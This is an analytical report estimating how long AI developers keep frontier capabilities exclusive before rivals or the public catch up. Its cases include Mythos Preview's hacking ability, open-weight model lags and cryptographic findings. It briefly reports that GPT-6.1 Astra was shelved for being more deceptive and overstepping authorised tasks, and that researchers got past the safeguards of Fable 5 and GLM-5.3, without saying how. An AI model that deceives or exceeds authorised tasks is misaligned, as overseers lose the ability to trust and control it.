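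*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay that appeared on two discussion forums, objects that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files, and that the small models had received hints about what to look for. Fort had himself written that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. He replied in the essay's comments that the better evidence was AISLE's full system, which had found previously unknown flaws in some of the most heavily checked software in the world.

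A reader named Chase Brower raised a more damaging problem. When Brower gave one of the small models the corrected version of the main example, it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the corrected code, and 12 of the 18 runs produced a false alarm. Three models called both the original and the corrected code vulnerable in every run. Their success on the original is therefore almost no evidence that they can detect the flaw, because they might have called any code vulnerable. Only one of the six models was right in every run on both versions.

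A second company, Vidoc Security, tested larger public models with a tool that let them search the code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the 27-year-old flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. This is a fairer comparison than AISLE's, and suggests that at least one model already on sale could find some of the flaws Anthropic had presented as evidence of a leap in capability.

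Both companies sell security services, and customers would have less reason to buy them if one restricted model did the work better. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, sell no such services and report something similar. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. The test was unusually hard because people had already searched curl with several AI tools and fixed the flaws they found.

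Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview stood out more for raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Its clear advance was in turning flaws into working attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

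It seems best to treat these as two capabilities. Anthropic probably never had the first, finding flaws, to itself. It had the second to itself for between a few weeks and several months. People outside the company lack the data for a firmer answer. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, points out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether the published successes were typical.

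### How Anthropic ended the restriction

Anthropic never planned to sell Mythos Preview itself to the public. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company would release similar models only once it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less powerful model. Willison found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for selected defenders. Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never fell back on the weaker model that handles risky requests.

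Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to improved safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the company moved people from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number working on safeguards.

Anthropic also had other reasons to release the model when it did. In April the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people, had reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. The prices are consistent with that report. Partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) fed into Mythos Preview, whereas Fable 5 cost $10. This is weak evidence, because prices also reflect competition. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a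 stock-market listing just over a week before the launch, and GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month. A company with these incentives might have released the model in June even if its safeguards had been slightly worse, and nothing in the public record distinguishes this explanation from the official account.

The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models on the market could do everything described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

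A model in this class became broadly available either on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had one, or on 1 July, after 127 days. The June date is better for measuring how long Anthropic chose to withhold it, because Anthropic did not choose the later interruption, but the July date better reflects when the public could rely on having the model.

Government restriction was also a reason for withholding in this episode, unlike with GPT-2. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A competitor's launch would normally end the wait, but a government that can hold back every leading domestic laboratory at once prevents that launch, at least until a foreign developer catches up.

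Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) announced that the less restricted version would again be available only to approved users. If the capability is defined as hacking ability with fewer safeguards, Anthropic had by then withheld it for more than six months and was still doing so.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

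OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it is at least as capable as the shelved model, which is likely but hard to check without published scores for that model, the public got the capability one or two months later than planned. OpenAI had withheld the earlier model because it misbehaved, so it only needed to train a better-behaved one rather than wait until the capability itself was safe to release.

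Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor Mythos Preview ever went on general sale under its own name, but the public waited only a few months for most of what each could do. A researcher who counted named models would record both as permanently withheld and get a very long average delay.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026 but are withholding the details, which would fit in a document. A competitor could read a stolen proof in an afternoon, without the large computers needed to use a stolen model.

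Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and which the US government wants everyone to adopt. The companies reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The companies did not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the second discovery ended the exclusive period before the public heard about them. If they found different ones, each company may have had exclusive knowledge of its own until the two compared notes. Both companies certainly had an AI model that could find weaknesses of this kind, and the government also knew the results.

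Time to public availability is a censored case, and without the dates of discovery even its minimum length is a guess.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to withhold details of the weaknesses their models found for years, because no single update can repair the old cryptography and every organisation that uses it has to switch. The two companies expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that authorities in the United States and Britain want the move to encryption that resists quantum computers finished by the beginning of 2031. It also cites a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If the weaknesses would help with that, publishing the method could expose old messages even after everyone had switched. However, anyone else who finds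 the same weaknesses can publish or exploit them.

### The dated record

The table separates the early version of Mythos Preview from the April one, since rivals caught up with them at different times.

| Case | Developer had it | Outsiders knew | Rival matched it | Public could use an equivalent | What ended the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | By February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | By August 2019 | 22 August 2019 | Imitation, then release on 5 November |
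| Google's Imagen | By May 2022 | 23 May 2022 | DALL-E 2 existed already | 22 August 2022 | A substitute |
| AlphaFold 3, code | By October 2023 | Results in October 2023, paper on 8 May 2024 | By 9 September 2024 | 9 September 2024 | Imitation, then release to academics on 11 November |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026, by a leak | By 30 April 2026 | By 30 April 2026, with safeguards | A rival's release |
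| Mythos Preview, April version | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Perhaps August 2026, from the trend | 9 June 2026, with safeguards | Release of a successor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Unknown | November 2026 | Release of a successor |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | "Recent months" before December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | Before 5 December 2026 | Not yet | Nothing so far |

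In every finished case, the public had something roughly equivalent within about six months of the developer's main announcement. That is much faster than the one to three years that research executives gave for duplicating a major industrial product. The difference is partly because copying software needs no new factory, and partly because equivalence is defined loosely enough that Stable Diffusion counts as a match for Imagen and a safeguarded chatbot counts as a match for a hacking tool. Someone who needed a model to download and modify would usually have waited longer, because open-weight models tend to trail the best ones.

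The intervals also start too late because, except for Mythos Preview, nobody outside the company knows when it first had the capability. Most are measured from the day the developer chose to mention it. AlphaFold 3, for example, is known only to have existed at least six months before its paper.

### Withholding that nobody announced

The table includes only developers that announced what they had or had the news leak, since the others leave no public record.

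OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. For about seven months, the company had a language model well ahead of anything on the market, and it spent much of that time on safety testing. The gap is known because OpenAI mentioned the training date at launch. If the company had abandoned GPT-4 during testing, there might be no public record of the model.

The publicly known cases probably make withholding look shorter than it is, because developers who announce a withheld model are likely to be planning a release, whether they want defenders to prepare or want attention. The Decoder quotes Willison's remark that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, although he thought the caution over Mythos was justified. A company that keeps a model private because it earns more by using it than by selling it has no such plan and no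 reason to announce the model.

It is less certain whether unannounced capabilities stay exclusive for longer. They might, because rivals get no hint of them, but laboratories with similar computers and methods can still reach the same results at about the same time, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Outsiders can miss improvements to a model they already know about because, as AISI pointed out, a large jump in ability does not always need a new release. The April version of Mythos Preview went to Anthropic's partners on 7 April, and for the next five weeks most public comparisons used results from the weaker version. AISI could correct this because Anthropic gave it the newer checkpoint to test.

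## Measured gaps between leading and following AI developers

Independent testers put the same questions to models from many developers, so they can measure how far one developer trails another without access to confidential dates. They count the days between a leader's model first reaching a score and a follower's model first reaching it. Most published series treat closed models as the leaders and open-weight models as the followers. Customers can use closed models only through a service the developer controls. The leading closed models are American and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so these series also roughly indicate the gap between the two countries.

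Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the day a developer published a model's trained parameters, or weights, and counts back to the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Such a lag grows daily and drops when a follower releases a better model, so it depends partly on the measurement date.

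Counting backwards can also make a follower look closer than it is. Suppose the leader's score jumps from 100 to 120 on 1 January, a follower scores 101 on 1 March, and nobody else reaches 120 until 1 August. Counting back from March to the date the leader passed 101 gives a lag of two months, but nobody matches the leader's new model for seven months.

In 2024, the measured gap may have been shorter than the time open models took to catch up. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, 71 days behind, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. By scores the research firm SemiAnalysis compiled, open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out in December, seven months after GPT-4o. The seven-month figure is the relevant one for a developer withholding a model, because it measures how long open models took to match GPT-4o.

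### Open-weight lags in 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking exercises and on simulated attacks on company networks. On the exercises, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

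AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one of these developers, Moonshot, had done so. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on 9 June, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

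Epoch AI keeps separate indexes for hacking and general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier general estimate of three months and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

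| Estimate | Tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
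| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated networks | 5 months |

These estimates differ partly because they concern different models. Raschka's three-month estimate is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after Epoch AI made its hacking estimate. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same day.

A model's lag can also differ between skills. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American assessment of hacking skill, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Hacking skill does not always spread more slowly than general ability, however. NIST, the American standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to a closed model from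 December 2025 and in hacking ability to one from February 2026.

A following developer may also withhold capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot may therefore have had a model that was better at hacking than the one AISI tested. If so, the public gap overstates how long Anthropic was ahead of Moonshot.

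Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend in *Prediction* and forecast that an open model would match the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

### What a score leaves out

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. Tuning is the more obvious explanation for a difference that large, though the private tests may instead cover skills that open models lack. If tuning is the cause, estimates of the lag based on public tests are several months too short.

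AISI limited each attempt at its short exercises to 2.5 million tokens. This could hide part of a leader's advantage, because AISI says elsewhere that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more exercises.

The same number of tokens costs different amounts with different models. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would narrow the gap on tasks where V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not on tasks it can't do at all.

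A high score on one test also doesn't show that a model has the capability a holder is worried about. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one test of flaw-finding but did worse on other security tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

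GLM-5.3 was still capable of some serious attacks. Epoch AI gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six versions for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after its announcement. It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival's safeguards look weak, but Epoch AI's Firefox result supports the claim about capability.

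Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts an actor as having caught up once it can use an "adequate substitute" for a specified capability. A model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws without being one for breaking into a network unaided. By that definition, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview for some purposes but not others.

### Gaps between the leading closed developers

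The leading closed developers follow one another much more closely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI passed that score 23 days after the release, and Anthropic passed it 79 days after the release. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.9, and Google passed that score 14 days later.

Anthropic took 70 days to release a model that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, but on the day GPT-5.3 Codex came out, Anthropic had a model available that scored only 0.6 points lower. Its lag was either 70 days or zero, depending on whether a 0.6-point difference matters. It probably doesn't, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is about 11 points wide.

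The gaps were still short in the autumn. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), OpenAI released its model the same month and Google in October, so OpenAI matched Fable 5.1 within 29 days and Google within 52. Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and neither company had matched it by 23 October.

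### Time inside the laboratory

All these gaps are measured from the date a leader released a model, but the leader had the model earlier. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, according to Epoch AI's table. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 105 days before the public did. Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a leader has a major advance before releasing it.

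That range comes from unusual models. Routine updates are probably held for less time, perhaps a month or two, but this is a guess. OpenAI released five successive versions of GPT-5 between November 2025 and April 2026, four to eight weeks apart. Each version may have been older than those gaps suggest, because a laboratory can test several models at once.

Followers also have models before they release them. If the leader keeps a model for a time d₁ before release, the follower keeps its matching one for d₂, and the releases are g apart, then

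exclusive period = g + d₁ − d₂.

The gap between two public releases matches the time the leader had a capability alone only if both developers hold their models equally long before release. If a leader releases a model after holding it for four months, and a follower releases an equally capable one four months later after holding it for one month, the leader had the capability alone for seven months. The public gap is only four. Among the leading closed developers, delays before release are longer than most gaps between releases, so the order of release does not show who had a capability first.

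The time a developer keeps a model internal always adds to the time before its capabilities are publicly available. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 253 days later, on 4 November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as that early version, which is likely, anyone could download a comparable model a little more than eight months after Anthropic's staff had theirs. The gap is less than five months when counted from the announcement of Mythos 5.

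### The same theorem twice

Proofs of the same theorem are a more direct test of rediscovery than equal scores, which two models can reach with different strengths. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. The proofs differed at key steps, so neither company is likely to have copied the other's finished work. Both had reason to publish quickly, so the period when only one of them had a proof probably lasted days or weeks. A second discovery was far more likely here than for the average protein structure in Hill and Stein's data, because the two companies had models of similar strength and shared a famous goal.

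OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about whether OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was independent. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on 8 September 2026, after about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

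On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's publication, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The two groups proved different theorems, so the 73-day gap does not measure how long either group had a result to itself.

If Buckmaster is right, a rival with thousands of agents needed only a rumour about a promising method to imitate it and finish first. If OpenAI is right, two groups were independently close to solving one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Outsiders would need both groups' dated records to tell which account is correct. In either case, a lead in unpublished research gave little protection against a rival with that much computing power.

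### How followers catch up and what slows them

Published research is the cheapest way to catch up. Open-weight models also help, because a follower can download one and continue training it instead of training from scratch. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which expensive experiments failed. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its whole capability at once, but the theft doesn't affect any measured gap.

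A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a leader's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. 佘 describes how American agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI acted against distillation in 2026. Chinese developers then released no flagship model for about two months, which some people took as proof that they had depended on it.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the charge because it improved after the countermeasures had begun. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out before Chinese developers fell quiet, and Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier.

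Developers can distill a leader's model only if they have access to it, so keeping a model entirely private prevents distillation. Open-weight models may therefore trail released models by less time than they would trail a withheld one, though how much less is unclear. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the restricted Mythos 5 at hacking, but the public could use Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5.

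Followers lack computing power more than anything else. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. At those shares and that rate, China would need a little over two years to accumulate what the United States has now. The measured lags are much shorter, at three to seven months. Chinese developers may be making up the difference through efficiency and imitation, but the national totals also exaggerate their disadvantage, because several American companies share the American capacity and use much of it to serve customers.

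Money also constrains developers of open models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have always been six to 18 months behind the best closed ones, and calls the stability of that gap remarkable given their developers' far smaller budgets. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training directly on user feedback. A developer that withholds a model from the public gives up most of that feedback.

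## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by months, whereas counts of independent discovery in science imply that discoveries stay exclusive for decades. To make such figures comparable, the table converts each rate into the chance that a secret still intact ends within a year and the median time a secret lasts, assuming that chance stays the same from year to year. For the gaps between AI releases, the table uses the measured gap as the median.

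| Evidence | What ended the secret | Chance per year | Median | Fit to a withheld AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American secrecy orders, 2020–24 | Official release | 0.26% | 260 years | Very poor: ignores rediscovery |
| Later patent rejections | Rediscovery | 0.8% | 86 years | Poor: many rivals gave up |
| Scientific papers | Rediscovery | 2–3% | 23–34 years | Fair for ideas few people seek |
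| Protein structures | Rediscovery | 4–8.5% | 8–17 years | Fair for goals with few rivals |
| First-of-their-kind protein structures | Rediscovery | 20% | 3 years | Fair for goals many teams share |
| One group's secret software flaws | Public discovery | 13.5% | 4–5 years | Good for one flaw, poor for a model |
| Successful patented products | Imitation | 20% | 3 years | Poor: rivals could buy the product |
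| Major new products, 1967–86 | Competing product | 25% | 2.4 years | Poor, for the same reason |
| Major unpatented inventions | Imitation | 21–50% | 1–3 years | Fair once a rival is trying |
| Leaks from a group of 5,000 | Leak | 2–51% | 1–34 years | Unclear: motives differ |
| Serious Chrome flaws, first month | Second report | 58% | 10 months | Good for flaws many people seek |
| Samba flaws, 2026 | Second report | 81% | 5 months | Good, but one developer's impression |
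| Open-weight AI models | Imitation or parallel work | 70–94% | 3–7 months | Good for a downloadable substitute |
| Announced cases of withheld AI models | Release, imitation or substitute | 94% | 3 months | Good, but announced cases only |
| Leading closed AI developers | Parallel work | Over 95% | 2–11 weeks | Good for general abilities |
| Declassified discoveries | Rediscovery or espionage | Not convertible | – | Only the rediscovered ones are known |
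| Documented shelved inventions | Various | Not convertible | – | Only the ones that emerged are known |
| Surveys of idle patents | None observed | Not convertible | – | No follow-up over time |
| Lists of multiple discoveries | Rediscovery | Not convertible | – | No count of single discoveries |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what counts as the end of a withholding period. The AI data count a rival developer reaching a similar score, while the protein data require nearly the same structure. A substitute usually appears before a close match, so the AI medians would be longer if they used the stricter criterion.

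Estimates also use different starting dates. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one estimate based on release dates put Chinese models less than two months behind. Another, which allowed for Anthropic having had Mythos internally since February, put the gap at about six months.

### Which past cases to compare

In April 2026, a forecaster could have described Claude Mythos Preview's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks in several accurate ways, each with a different median. The median would have been 260 years for an invention that a government might order secret, 23 to 34 years for a scientific result, four to five years for a secret way into other people's computers, one to three years for a major industrial invention, and two to 11 weeks for an advance by a leading AI developer. Anthropic actually had the skill to itself for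 between a few weeks and several months.

This is the reference-class problem, and calculation can't determine which class is right. The AI class looks obvious here in hindsight, but a forecaster needs reasons for choosing it that are available beforehand.

The most useful reasons concern rivals with both the means and a motive to try to develop the same capability. GCHQ had almost no such rivals when it thought of public-key cryptography, and kept the idea to itself for nearly five years. Anthropic had at least two, OpenAI and Google, which usually match its released models within weeks.

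It also matters whether those rivals are on the same research path. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Jack Clark said Anthropic's work with earlier models had led it to expect its next very large model to have hacking ability without anyone having to draw it out. The Decoder reports that AISI similarly regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that trains a comparable model should get comparable skills, and the gaps between leading developers are the right comparison. A method that came from one team's unusual idea would be better compared with the scientific papers.

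Replicating a capability can cost far more than building a substitute for it. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thought smaller models might achieve results comparable to Mythos's with more skill, careful prompting and better tools. If he is right, a skilled team could have had a cheap substitute for some purposes long before anyone could afford to train an equal model.

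An unskilled attacker with a home computer would probably have had to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year. For a holder worried mainly about such attackers, a median of up to a year is more relevant than the three to seven months for open-weight models of any size.

The imitation figures apply only when rivals can buy or use the capability, because otherwise they have nothing to copy. If a model has been announced but rivals can't access it, the estimate falls between the imitation and rediscovery figures, because they at least know what to aim for.

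When the criteria point to different classes, a forecaster can give each class a weight. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a capability has close rivals and a hazard of 3.2 a year, and a 30 per cent chance that it has one distant rival and a hazard of 0.062. The share still exclusive after t years is

S(t) = 0.7e^(−3.2t) + 0.3e^(−0.062t).

The median is about four and a half months, but there is a 22 per cent chance that the holder is still alone after five years. Averaging the two hazards instead would give a similar median, just under four months, but almost no chance of lasting five years, which would badly mislead a holder planning for the long term.

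### Secrets that never enter the data

The three-month median for withheld AI models comes from the six finished cases since 2019 (the full GPT-2, Imagen, AlphaFold 3, the early and April versions of Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.1 Astra). Each case runs from the first date on which the developer is known to have had the model until the public had some equivalent. Together the six cases lasted 772 days, or 2.1 years, assuming 50 days for GPT-6.1 Astra. That gives a hazard of 2.8 endings a year. The effective sample is even smaller than six, because two of the cases are versions of one model.

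Censored cases, in which the capability is still withheld, raise the estimated median because they add to the total time withheld but not to the number of releases. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI had known of their cryptographic weaknesses for three months, the median would rise from 89 days to about 99.

Unannounced capabilities could affect the estimate much more. If developers were also hiding six models, each for a year so far with no public equivalent, the total time withheld would be 8.1 years for the same six endings, and the median would be 11 months. With 20 such models, the median would be about two and a half years. The number of unannounced models is a guess, so the estimate should be a range that depends on it.

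Many hidden narrow techniques are more plausible than many hidden large advances. Only a few developers can train a leading model, and they match one another's public models within weeks. To hide 20 large advances for a year each, they would have to be much further apart in private than in public. But a laboratory could have dozens of narrow techniques that no outsider would notice.

The starting date can introduce a second error. If a rival had matched a model before anyone outside knew of it, the case would probably never have entered the list. Strictly, each case should count only from the day outsiders learned of it. This correction removes just 30 days here, all from the early version of Mythos Preview, and shortens the median by about three days. It would make a large difference for inventions that stayed unknown for decades until a historian found them.

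The best remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they end. Researchers could list every advance in AISI's or Epoch AI's test results on the day it appears and follow each one until a rival matches it, treating any that are still unmatched as censored. For private capabilities, a government or auditor with access to several laboratories could keep a sealed list of which capabilities each laboratory had and when.

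### A forecast with close rivals and one without

In the first forecast, a holder has three rivals who would each take 12 months on average, and a leak would take five years on average. Each rival adds a hazard of 1 per year and leaks add 0.2, for a total of 3.2 per year. The median is 0.693/3.2 years, or about 2.6 months.

This forecast suits a general ability that several laboratories are already approaching, such as skill at hacking, programming or mathematics. It gives a 43 per cent chance that one laboratory's sole possession of such an ability would end within 65 days, the longest that Anthropic can have had the early version of Mythos Preview to itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back for four months. Under this forecast, a laboratory that waited four months would have about a one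 in three chance of still being the only one with the ability.

The second forecast assumes a single rival with a 6 per cent chance of success each year and no risk of leaks. The hazard is 0.062 and the median about 11 years. Only an unusual AI capability would fit these assumptions. A hospital company might use its private records to train a model that detects a rare disease years early, while the only other company with similar records is working on something else. A training method discovered by accident might also fit if others can't infer it from the finished model.

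| Forecast | Inputs | Median exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | Three rivals averaging 12 months, leaks averaging five years | 2.6 months |
| Close rivals | The same, without leaks | 2.8 months |
| Close rivals | Two rivals averaging 18 months, same leaks | 5.4 months |
| Close rivals | Five rivals averaging six months, same leaks | 3.5 weeks |
| Close rivals | Three rivals waiting for the same advance, same leaks | 6.9 months |
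| Close rivals | Three rivals whose hazards rise steadily from zero, same leaks | 6 months |
| One distant rival | 6% a year, no leaks | 11 years |
| One distant rival | 3% a year, no leaks | 23 years |
| One distant rival | 12% a year, no leaks | 5.4 years |
| One distant rival | 6% a year, leaks averaging five years | 2.6 years |
| One distant rival | 6% a year at first, hazard doubling every two years, no leaks | 4.6 years |

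These inputs give a median of about one to seven months with close rivals and about three to 23 years with a distant one. Outcomes would also vary by chance. Even if the original inputs were exactly right, the middle 80 per cent of outcomes would range from 12 days to nearly nine months with close rivals, and from under two years to 37 years with a distant one.

The assumption of a constant hazard matters as much as the number of rivals. It implies that every rival has some chance of finishing in the first week, which is reasonable if they are already well advanced but not if they have to start from nothing. If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero, and each rival still takes 12 months on average, the median time for the first of the three to finish more than doubles, to six months.

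The leak risk that hardly affects the first forecast cuts the median of the second from 11 years to 2.6. In about three out of four cases, the secret would leak before the rival succeeded. A long exclusive period therefore needs very good security as well as slow rivals. Nolan recounts that after the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools, attackers used some of the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history.

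The five-year average for leaks is an assumption, and it applies only to leaks that let someone else use the capability. Anthropic's accidental exposure of files about Mythos in March 2026 wouldn't count, because it didn't give anyone the model.

### How real forecasts turned out

Forecasts about Mythos Preview are now old enough to check. Clark made one at a Semafor conference in Washington on 13 April 2026, six days after the announcement. According to Washington Technology, he called Mythos "not a special model", expected other companies to have systems just like it "in a few months", and expected Chinese open-weight models with the same capabilities "a year to a year and a half later".

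He was roughly right about other companies. Seventeen days after he spoke, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview. Judging from the trend in Epoch AI's index, matching the stronger April version probably took until about August, which would fit "a few months".

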